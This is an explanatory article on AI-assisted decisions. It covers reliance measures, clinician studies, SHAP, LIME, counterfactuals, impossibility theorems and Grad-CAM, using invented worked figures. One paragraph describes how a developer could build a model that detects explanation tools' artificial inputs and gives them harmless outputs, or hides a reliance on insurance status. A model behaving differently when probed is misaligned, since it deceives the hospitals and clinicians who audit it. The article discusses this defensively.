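# Feature-based explanations, similar cases and uncertainty cues in AI-assisted decisions

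## The prediction, the person who decides and the three kinds of aid

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model makes a prediction about a case and a person decides what to do. A hospital model estimates the chance that a patient will get worse, and a doctor decides whether to call the intensive care team. A risk tool estimates whether a defendant will commit another offence, and a judge decides on bail. At a child maltreatment hotline, a call worker sees a risk score beside an incoming report and decides whether the family needs a closer look. The user is the professional who sees the prediction and makes the decision, not the patient, defendant or claimant it concerns. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define the user's role solely by the discretion to override the model. The user also remains responsible for the final decision.

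There are several reasons for a person to make the final decision, even though letting the model decide alone would often be cheaper. A prediction does not determine what to do. A 40% risk of reoffending does not settle whether someone should await trial in jail, and a high chance of deterioration does not settle whether a frail patient wants intensive care. A model also works only from its inputs, whereas a nurse may have noticed that the patient stopped making sense an hour ago. And somebody has to answer for the result, to the family or to an appeal court. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 studies, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite safety, ethical and legal concerns about leaving decisions to the model alone. They also argue for keeping the model, because people working without one can be slow and inaccurate. On some tasks, such as telling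 fake hotel reviews from real ones, unaided people perform close to chance.

The arrangement rests on the assumption that users can spot the model's mistakes. A prediction alone gives them very little help with this, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. So designers add an aid, which is anything that appears beside a prediction to help the user judge it.

### One patient, three questions

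Take an invented patient on a hospital ward. The patient, the model and all the figures are made up. The model puts this patient's chance of deteriorating within 24 hours at 72%. The average patient's chance is 20%. The model's overall accuracy is 88%, meaning that when it sorts patients into those who will deteriorate and those who will not, it sorts 88 out of 100 correctly. (That is less impressive than it sounds. Since only 20% of patients deteriorate, calling every patient stable would be right 80 times out of 100.)

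The doctor may want to know why the figure is so high for this patient, which feature scores can help explain. A feature is one item of the model's input, such as age or a blood test result, and its score is a number for how much it raised or lowered this prediction. Here the scores would account for the 52 percentage points between the average patient and this one. If most of the rise comes from falling blood pressure, the doctor can measure it. If it comes from a sensor she knows is faulty, she has grounds for an override.

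Or she may ask what happened to similar patients. Similar-case retrieval finds the past cases closest to the present one and shows their known outcomes, so that she can compare the prediction with them. These cases also give the model's local accuracy, the share of them it predicted correctly, which may be well above or below 88%.

Uncertainty cues show how sure the model is. They include the confidence score, which is the probability the model attaches to its own prediction, as well as lists of possible answers and abstention, where the model withholds a prediction and leaves the case to the user. For a yes-or-no prediction, the risk figure determines both the prediction and the confidence score. At 72%, the prediction is "will deteriorate", with a confidence score of 72%. At 51%, the prediction would have been the same, but the user would have had much less reason to rely on it. Lai and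 colleagues note that, in theory, users should turn to their own judgement or other resources when confidence is low, provided that the estimates are reliable.

The doctor most needs to know whether the prediction is right, and each aid offers only indirect evidence of that. A model can reach a wrong prediction from sensible-looking features. The similar patients may differ from this patient in the one respect that matters, and the model can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

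Lai and colleagues sort what designers have given users into four groups: predictions, information about a particular prediction, information about the model as a whole, and elements of the system that change how people work with it. Feature scores, similar cases and uncertainty cues all belong to information about a particular prediction, as do if-then rules, written reasons and counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the record would have reversed the prediction. The 88% accuracy figure belongs to information about the model. Because it is the same for every patient, it can help the doctor decide how much to rely on the model in general, but not which predictions to doubt. The last group covers workflow and control, such as having users record their own judgement before they see the model's, or showing the prediction only on request.

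Researchers have studied feature scores much more than the other two aids. The survey lists about 30 studies that showed users feature scores, 14 that showed them some form of uncertainty and 11 that showed them similar cases. Few participants were experts in the field they had to make decisions about.

### Following and overriding

Reliance, in this research, means behaviour: following the model's prediction or overriding it. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the doctor uses the model for 100 patients, with these (again invented) results:

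| | Doctor follows the model | Doctor overrides the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 80 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (under-reliance) | 88 |
| **Model wrong** | 9 (over-reliance) | 3 (appropriate reliance) | 12 |
| **Total** | 89 | 11 | 100 |

She followed 9 of the 12 wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 75%. She overrode 8 of the 88 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 9%. She relied appropriately in 83 of the 100 cases (80 + 3). With yes-or-no predictions, 83% is also the accuracy of her final decisions, since overriding a wrong "yes" produces a right "no". The model alone would have scored 88%.

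Schoeffer and colleagues' breakdown of accuracy explains the gap. Final accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the right overrides minus the wrong ones, which here gives 88 + 3 − 8 = 83. A user improves on the model, which they call complementarity, only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard with a good model, since random overrides here would be right only 12% of the time. The doctor's were right 3 times out of 11, or 27%, so she has some ability to spot errors but still makes the results worse. An aid therefore has to shift her overrides from the model's right predictions to its wrong ones.

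This table counts each prediction as right or wrong, so a probability fits it a little awkwardly. If the invented patient stays stable, the prediction counts as wrong and an override counts as a success, even though 28 of every 100 patients with a well-calibrated 72% prediction would also stay stable. The rates are therefore meaningful over many decisions but have very little meaning for a single one.

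Many studies report a simpler measure, how often users agree with the model. The doctor agrees with it 89% of the time and makes 83 right decisions. A colleague who followed all 88 right predictions and one of the 12 wrong ones would also agree 89% of the time, but would make 99 right decisions. At the other extreme, a user who followed all 12 wrong predictions and 77 of the right ones would have the same agreement rate and make 77 right decisions. The range is wider with a weaker model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7% of the time and a user who follows it 66.7% of the time. The user's decisions could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time.

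Final accuracy can also mislead. If an aid reassured the first doctor so much that she stopped overriding the model altogether, her accuracy would rise from 83% to 88%, and the aid would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But her over-reliance would rise from 75% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an aid can improve decisions solely by making people follow the model more often, without making them any better at telling good predictions from bad.

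Medical studies seldom measure how often clinicians agree with wrong advice from a model. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Eighteen of them recorded what the clinicians did with the model's advice. Eight of those measured agreement, and only two measured agreement with wrong advice.

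Even studies that report over-reliance measure it in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of which had users decide once alone and again after seeing the prediction. Several of the measures count only the cases in which the user and the model initially disagreed, because a user who already agreed with the model may not have relied on it. Many of the 80 right predictions that the doctor followed, for example, may have matched what she would have decided anyway. But an experiment that reports over-reliance as a share of initial disagreements can't be compared directly with one that reports it as a share of all wrong predictions.

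Asking users how much they trust the model is an even worse measure of appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on telling in each case whether the model is right. The doctor with 83 right decisions and the doctor with 99 might both rate their trust at four out of five. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following a prediction, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence matter too. A doctor with ten minutes left on her shift, for example, may go along with a model she distrusts. Jackson and colleagues did find that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI predicted how readily they accepted its advice in 10 of 11 studies, but this doesn't show whether they accepted it in the right cases.

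### Physicians with a wrong label and the evidence against it

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (PLOS Digital Health), Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI classification once patient outcomes contradicted it. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. Thirty had an AI label of "highly sensitive" to a new drug, and the other 30 had a label of "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict response to the drug, which was the same in both groups.

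In the first experiment, the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%, whatever the patient's label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so many patients went without a treatment that would have helped them. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

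The physicians' choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who roughly tallied recoveries would have seen results that seemed to confirm the label. To detect the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

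That explanation does not apply to the second experiment, in which the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the number of recoveries would have been about the same in both groups, and the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still came to believe that the drug worked, and that it worked better for patients labelled "highly sensitive". They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for those patients and 47.2 for the others, and treated 78% and 37% of them respectively.

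In the first experiment, physicians also rated how reliable the AI had been, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. A physician's rating did not predict how closely his or her treatment choices tracked the labels, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the physicians whom the labels misled most. The researchers had expected a link, and most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had found one.

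It is uncertain how far this finding applies to a real ward. Every participant saw AI labels, so there is no comparison with physicians who had no labels or had labels from a human colleague. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among lay participants, using labels that were not presented as an AI's, which suggests that the problem is authoritative-looking labels in general. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had tested the system. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the labels may therefore have been sensible, since doctors learn to work within established classifications. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend this way, because they concerned how well the drug had worked and the physicians had just seen 60 outcomes.

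The labels came without feature scores or a confidence score. The physicians did have a series of past cases with known outcomes, the kind of data that similar-case retrieval uses, but most of them did not put the cases together. A display that set the treated patients of both groups side by side would have shown them the comparison. Only experiments can determine whether users act on such a display when it conflicts with the model's prediction.

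## Feature scores for case records

Feature scores are meant to answer the doctor's first question, why the figure is so high for this patient. A case record is a table of facts and measurements about one person, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a common way to compute the scores for a model that uses such records. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the 52-percentage-point difference between the average patient's 20% and this patient's 72%.

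### How SHAP divides the 52 points

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only two features: breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. SHAP needs a prediction for every combination of known and unknown features. With neither known, the prediction is the average, 20%. With only lactate known, it is 40%, which the software calculates by fixing lactate at this patient's value, filling in breathing rates from other patients and averaging the model's predictions. Breathing rate alone gives 35%, and both together give 72%.

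How much lactate adds depends on whether breathing rate is already known, so SHAP goes through every order and takes the average:

| Order in which the features become known | Lactate adds | Breathing rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then breathing rate | 40 − 20 = 20 | 72 − 40 = 32 |
| Breathing rate, then lactate | 72 − 35 = 37 | 35 − 20 = 15 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **28.5** | **23.5** |

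The two scores add up to 52. For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, M is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features it is always one half, so lactate's score is ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (72 − 35) = 28.5.

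Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule because it is the only one with all three of these properties. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A feature that is missing from the record scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

The averaging hides an interaction between the two features that a doctor might want to know about. Separately, the features raise the prediction by 20 and 15 points, a total of 35. The other 17 points arise only when both values are known, and SHAP splits them equally between the features. A bar chart of 28.5 and 23.5 looks as if each feature had acted on its own.

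The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Two features give four combinations, 20 give about a million, and 55 give about 36 quadrillion. In practice, software estimates the scores from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts that work only for certain types of model.

### LIME's local linear model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some features switched off at random, and runs the model on all of them. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. The software then fits a linear model, which is just a weighted sum of the features, by choosing the coefficients that minimise

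Σ over copies z of π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f(z) is the real model's prediction for a copy, g(z) is the linear model's, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the patient. The coefficients are the feature scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in the sum, so that a person can read it.

The invented record has four possible copies, with predictions of 72%, 40%, 35% and 20%. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's closeness, LIME scores lactate at 31.3 points and breathing rate at 26.3. If each switched-off feature cuts closeness to a tenth, the scores are 35.5 and 30.5. Neither pair adds up to the 52-point difference between the highest and lowest predictions, and the doctor would not know which setting the developer had picked. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of the weighting π makes the same calculation return the Shapley values. They criticise LIME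 for choosing π by rule of thumb.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when the model is highly non-linear even for cases very similar to the patient's, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations for people affected by decisions, who may want to contest a decision or get a better result next time, but developers now also show them to professionals.

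For the invented patient, one counterfactual might be "Had lactate been 2.0 instead of 4.2, with everything else the same, the prediction would have been 'will stay stable'", and another might be "Had the breathing rate been 17 instead of 28, the prediction would have been 'will stay stable'." Both can be true. Wachter and colleagues' ideal is the smallest change, but finding it requires deciding how many breaths per minute are equivalent to one unit of lactate. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the nearest one.

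They also stress that such a statement describes only the model, which may not match reality. A sedative would slow this patient's breathing and might well bring the predicted risk below 50%, but it could also kill the patient.

### What the doctor can check

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then compares the list with what she knows about flu. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, call this kind of comparison local plausibility checking.

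Feature scores can help a doctor check whether the model relied on sensible grounds. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the outcome. A model trained on it could look accurate in tests and fail on new patients, but the ID number would show up among the top scores. They also examined a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Researchers in cardiac surgery now routinely report SHAP scores for risk models, and the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* credits such methods with helping to reveal implausible model behaviour.

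The doctor can also check whether the model missed something she knows. Suppose the invented patient had an epileptic seizure half an hour ago. A seizure can briefly raise lactate without meaning that the patient is about to deteriorate. If the record doesn't mention the seizure, the model cannot account for it, and a lactate score of 28.5 points gives the doctor a good reason to doubt the 72%. Without the scores, she might not have connected the seizure to the prediction.

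But if she finds nothing wrong, she has learned very little about whether the prediction is right. The software computes the scores from the model and the data, which don't include what later happens to the patient. If 100 patients have the same lactate and breathing rate, they all get a prediction of 72% and scores of 28.5 and 23.5. If the model is well calibrated, about 72 of them will deteriorate, and their charts will be identical to those of the 28 or so who don't.

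The adding-up rule can also make a wrong prediction look convincing. Because the scores must total 52, at least one must be well above zero, so every high-risk prediction comes with apparent reasons. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, one senior doctor said a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again. That helps a doctor whose first view was mistaken, but it can mislead one who was right to disagree with the model.

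### Baselines, correlated features and conflicting methods

Even as descriptions of the model, the scores have several technical faults. The simplest is that they depend on the baseline, the group or record with which the software compares the patient. Suppose a hospital replaced the average ward patient with the average patient in a high-dependency unit, whose predicted risk is 50%. The scores would have to add up to 22. Many of those patients also have raised lactate, so the predicted risk might be 48% with lactate alone and 70% with breathing rate alone. Breathing rate would then score 22 and lactate, which came first in the old chart, would score 0, even though the patient, the model and the prediction were unchanged. Both charts are correct, but a doctor who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison her chart shows.

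Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Sick patients, for example, often have both high lactate and fast breathing. Lundberg and Lee allow a shortcut that treats features as independent, which pairs this patient's lactate with other patients' breathing rates. Many of these combinations rarely occur on a ward, so the training data contained few examples of them, yet the scores include the model's predictions for them.

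The alternative is to draw breathing rates only from patients with similar lactate, but this can give a score to a feature the model never uses. If the model used lactate and ignored breathing rate, lactate alone would give 72%. But fast breathing suggests high lactate, so the average prediction for patients who breathe this fast might still be 35%, not 20%. Breathing rate would then score ½ × (35 − 20) + ½ × (72 − 72) = 7.5 points. A doctor who knew that the breathing sensor was faulty might override the prediction for no reason.

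Different methods can also give different scores for the same prediction, as with the LIME figures above. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a neural network that recommends insulin doses. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference record to the patient's record and adds up how strongly the model reacts to each feature along the way. Patients' ages had no significant correlation with the SHAP scores for age, and their kidney function had none with the Integrated Gradients scores for kidney function. He and colleagues regard both results as contrary to medical knowledge. The results don't show whether the methods or the model went wrong, and a doctor looking at two conflicting charts couldn't tell either.

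### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether a user can infer from a feature's score what the model would do if that feature changed a little. For example, a user might want to know whether the predicted risk would rise if lactate rose, or whether a sensor affects the prediction at all. People often take a positive score to mean that more of the feature raises the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that the feature makes no difference.

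Their theorems cover methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and linear, meaning that if the model merely adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. For such methods, and for any family of models rich enough to include simple bent-line functions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

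specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the doctor wants to know whether the model reacts to lactate. Sensitivity is how often she answers correctly when it does, and specificity is how often she answers correctly when it doesn't, each measured on the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip gives 50% for both, and by the theorem, no rule based on the score can guarantee better.

When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as this patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models use only lactate, and both give this patient 72% and average 20% over all patients. Lactate scores 52 points in each, yet as lactate passes the patient's value, the prediction may be rising in one model while in the other it has peaked and is falling. The score depends on baseline patients whose lactate may be far from this patient's, so it doesn't answer the doctor's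 question, which is about values close to this patient's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the family has both.

To test whether this was only a worst case, they also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. They took 20 examples from each dataset and tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably, and on images no method did much better than chance.

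These experiments are more worrying for hospitals than the theorems are, but they cover only neural networks, and some clinical software uses decision-tree models. SHAP still divides the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for a given case among the features, and for a purely linear model it also shows the local behaviour. But a lactate score of 28.5 doesn't justify concluding that the risk will fall if lactate falls, and a score of zero doesn't justify concluding that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that made the second inference, treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

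The proof also suggests that developers could manipulate scores deliberately. If any score can go with any local behaviour, a developer could in principle build a model that reacts strongly to a patient's insurance status around the cases that matter, while insurance still gets a score of zero. SHAP and LIME can be manipulated in another way, because both run the model on artificial records. A developer could design a model to detect these records and give harmless predictions for them, but quite different predictions for real patients. A hospital that buys a model cannot rule out either kind of manipulation by looking at the score charts.

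### What later work has repaired

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead of using the scores, for example by changing lactate and running the model again to see whether its output changes. Their formula for the reliability of this test implies that about five random queries would detect a reaction to one feature more than 90% of the time, if a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1% and the output never changes faster than the input. The test would never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when features can act in combination, and they estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. A ward system could easily offer the one-feature version by letting the doctor type in a different lactate value and see the new prediction.

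A promising way to handle correlated features is to score them in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, a result it presents as bleaker than Bilodeau and colleagues'. It also proves that group scores can succeed in such cases. In the invented case, lactate and breathing rate would share one score of 52 points, so nobody would have to decide how to split it. However, the doctor could no longer separate the contribution of a faulty sensor from that of a sound blood test.

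He and colleagues address the hidden interactions with a variant of Shapley values that gives pairs of features their own scores, so the invented patient would have 20 points for lactate, 15 for breathing rate and 17 for the combination. They also have specialists write medical constraints into the calculation. In one case, a patient's insulin dose had gone down and blood sugar had gone up, but this combination counted in the explanation as a reason to recommend less insulin. With the constraint, it counted as a reason to recommend more. The share of explanation items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

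The constraints are risky because they can hide a model's errors. "Correct" here means that specialists agreed with the item as a statement about insulin. If the model did treat rising blood sugar as a reason to lower the dose, the original explanation accurately showed a dangerous error, and the corrected one hides it. The plausibility check cannot reveal such errors if explanations always agree with medical knowledge.

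In their checklist for explainable AI (XAI), *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers recompute the feature scores on resampled data or retrained models and report how much the scores vary. They also recommend measuring how often different methods agree on the direction of an effect, and considering combining several methods. This could at least warn a doctor when the order of the top features is unstable, but it cannot correct an error that all the methods share.

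A counterfactual such as "had lactate been 2.0" covers a single value. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals that cover a range, which for lactate might read "had lactate been anywhere between 1.0 and 2.3". In the study, 236 online participants estimated house prices with a model's help. Those who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation, and more often chose to let the model decide. Feature scores and single-value counterfactuals had no significant effect on the estimates or on how often participants let the model decide. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, though, and results from lay people pricing houses may not apply to doctors on a ward.

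### What clinicians think of the scores

Clinicians like feature scores. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to deteriorate within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order: feature scores from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual, and an if-then rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, from −2 to +2, and could revise their own list of the five features that mattered most.

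| | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Raised understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average number of changes to the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature scores led by a small but statistically significant margin in all three rows. When participants rated the three types again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Haas and colleagues heard similar preferences in interviews with 15 German cardiovascular professionals, who found SHAP charts the most intuitive, valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, and thought rules too superficial. The ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also favoured SHAP.

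Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put feature scores first. Their study doesn't support that advice if the aim is better decisions, because the participants made no treatment decisions. All five patients were high-risk by design, the participants knew the model had flagged each patient, and no case included a wrong prediction. A clinician who moved lactate up her list after seeing the scores may have learned something about the patient or just copied the model.

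### What the scores do to decisions

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Vienna in which explanations affected physicians' trust and decisions differently. The 32 physicians had four hours to work through the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival, saw a computer system's estimate, and then gave a final estimate. They believed that they were working with two AI systems, only one of which came with explanations. Both actually gave the same advice, and a random half of the cases came with a chart of influential factors.

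Laxar and colleagues measured how far each physician moved towards the advice. For example, a physician who starts at 60%, is advised 40% and settles on 54% has moved 6 of the 20 points, which is a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, not a significant difference. But when asked months later how much they had trusted each system, the physicians gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without.

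The values in the charts were random and some of the factors were fictional, so the extra trust that the physicians recalled cannot have come from accurate information about how the system assessed each patient. Some physicians questioned particular factors, which may have cancelled out any persuasive effect on their estimates. The experiment cannot show whether genuine scores would have led more physicians to change their estimates. It also cannot show whether the final estimates were any better, because it measured how much they changed and not how accurate they were.

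*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* also found that explanations did not add to the strong influence of an AI's suggestions. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. They chose sometimes unaided, sometimes after seeing other doctors' doses, and sometimes after seeing the AI's suggested doses, with or without feature importance as an explanation. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had influenced them, so asking clinicians which aid they prefer is a poor way to find out which one affects their decisions.

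Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, report a more encouraging result. They had 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each diagnose eight patients from a description and a photograph of the throat. Participants had the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, for the first four patients and a mock-up of an AI for the other four. For 39 participants, the mock-up included bars showing the contributions of redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue. Participants detected 60% of the infections with the bars, against 10% with the checklist. They correctly cleared 65% of the healthy patients with the bars and 75% with the checklist, but this difference was not significant.

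The bars probably contributed little to this. No group saw the AI's advice alone, but another 39 participants saw it with only general figures on the AI's accuracy, and they correctly identified 62% of the infected patients and 77% of the healthy ones. The comparison with the checklist also favored the AI. The AI gave a plain "positive" or "negative", whereas the checklist put even the infected patients' chance of strep at only 11–17%, so a participant who followed it would have called them healthy. Because the AI was always right, anything that made people follow it would improve their accuracy, and the study could not detect over-reliance.

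Participants who saw the bars agreed with the AI 63% of the time, compared with 42% for the checklist, but rated their trust slightly lower, at 4.62 against 4.95 out of 7. They also wanted a confirmatory test for 51% of the healthy patients, compared with 30% for the checklist. It isn't surprising that participants felt safer with the Centor score, a familiar tool backed by professional bodies.

The insulin study by He and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the explanation. Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

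| | No AI | AI dose only | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The overall improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant, but the improvement after the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not. Practice may explain some of that later improvement, since the clinicians had already seen each patient twice by the third round. Most of the overall gain came from the junior clinicians. The system also made the senior clinicians more confident, although their doses hardly changed and were not noticeably more accurate.

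For ten cases, He and colleagues faked the explanation by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the clinicians. The AI's recommended dose stayed the same. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The system's benefit, scored by combining accuracy with confidence, shrank and in some cases turned into harm. The effect was strongest for junior clinicians.

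If the clinicians noticed that the explanation was nonsense and became less confident, they were applying the plausibility check as intended. But the recommended dose was as good as it had been without the fake explanation, so any clinician who abandoned it for that reason was under-relying on sound advice. The combined score doesn't separate lost confidence from worse doses. The study also didn't test the more dangerous combination of a wrong dose and a convincing explanation. Brown and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations led to poorer decisions when the model's prediction was wrong.

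## Heatmaps on medical images

A doctor can make sense of a feature score for lactate because lactate has a medical meaning. But an X-ray enters a model as a grid of brightness values, and a score for a single pixel would mean nothing to her. Software therefore draws the scores as colours over the image, often with red for the regions that raised the prediction most. This is called a heatmap or saliency map.

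The best-known method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it for convolutional neural networks, then the standard models for images (*Grad-CAM*, 2016).

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Suppose the model had used the invented patient's chest X-ray instead of the case record, and had again estimated the risk of deterioration at 72%. A convolutional network processes the image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later ones respond to larger structures, which might include a hazy patch of lung. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer because they contain the most meaningful patterns that can still be located in the image. The layers after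 it usually mix the positions together.

The software then works out how much each map matters to the prediction. For every cell of a map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for "will deteriorate" would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average of these gradients is the map's weight:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the model's score before its conversion into a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

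heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ over maps k of αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

A real network has many maps in its last layer. With only two, each of four cells, the sum is easy to follow. Say that one map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.6, while the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.4:

| Part of the X-ray | Hazy patches | Rib edges | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
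| Upper right | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower right | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image. The doctor sees a red area at the lower right and a fainter one at the lower left.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because these probably belong to other categories in the picture, such as the dog in a photograph of a cat and a dog. But in the upper half of this X-ray, the negative totals came from sharp rib edges that counted against deterioration, so the doctor will not see this evidence in the heatmap.

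The grid is also coarse. In the two example networks from Selvaraju and colleagues, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell would be 2.5 cm wide on an X-ray 35 cm wide. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells, which gives the red area a smooth outline that does not trace anything the model detected. Because each map has a single weight for the whole image, a cell can also turn red even though a higher value there would have lowered the score.

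Unlike SHAP scores, the values in a Grad-CAM map don't add up to the 52-point difference between this patient and the average one. If the software rescales every map so that its strongest cell is red, the maps for patients with predicted risks of 51% and 99% can have equally red patches.

An older approach is to cover one square of the X-ray at a time, rerun the model and record how far the prediction falls. A 14 × 14 grid takes 196 runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run forward through the network and part of one backward. Selvaraju and colleagues show an example in which the two approaches highlight very similar regions.

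Masking has the advantage of measuring a real change in the model's output. However, real X-rays don't have blank squares in them, so the model has to make predictions for images unlike its training data. SHAP and LIME have the same problem with artificial records. Masking can also miss areas that matter. If both lungs have a hazy patch and either would be enough for a high prediction, covering one changes the prediction very little, and the map may be almost blank.

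### The right place and the wrong diagnosis

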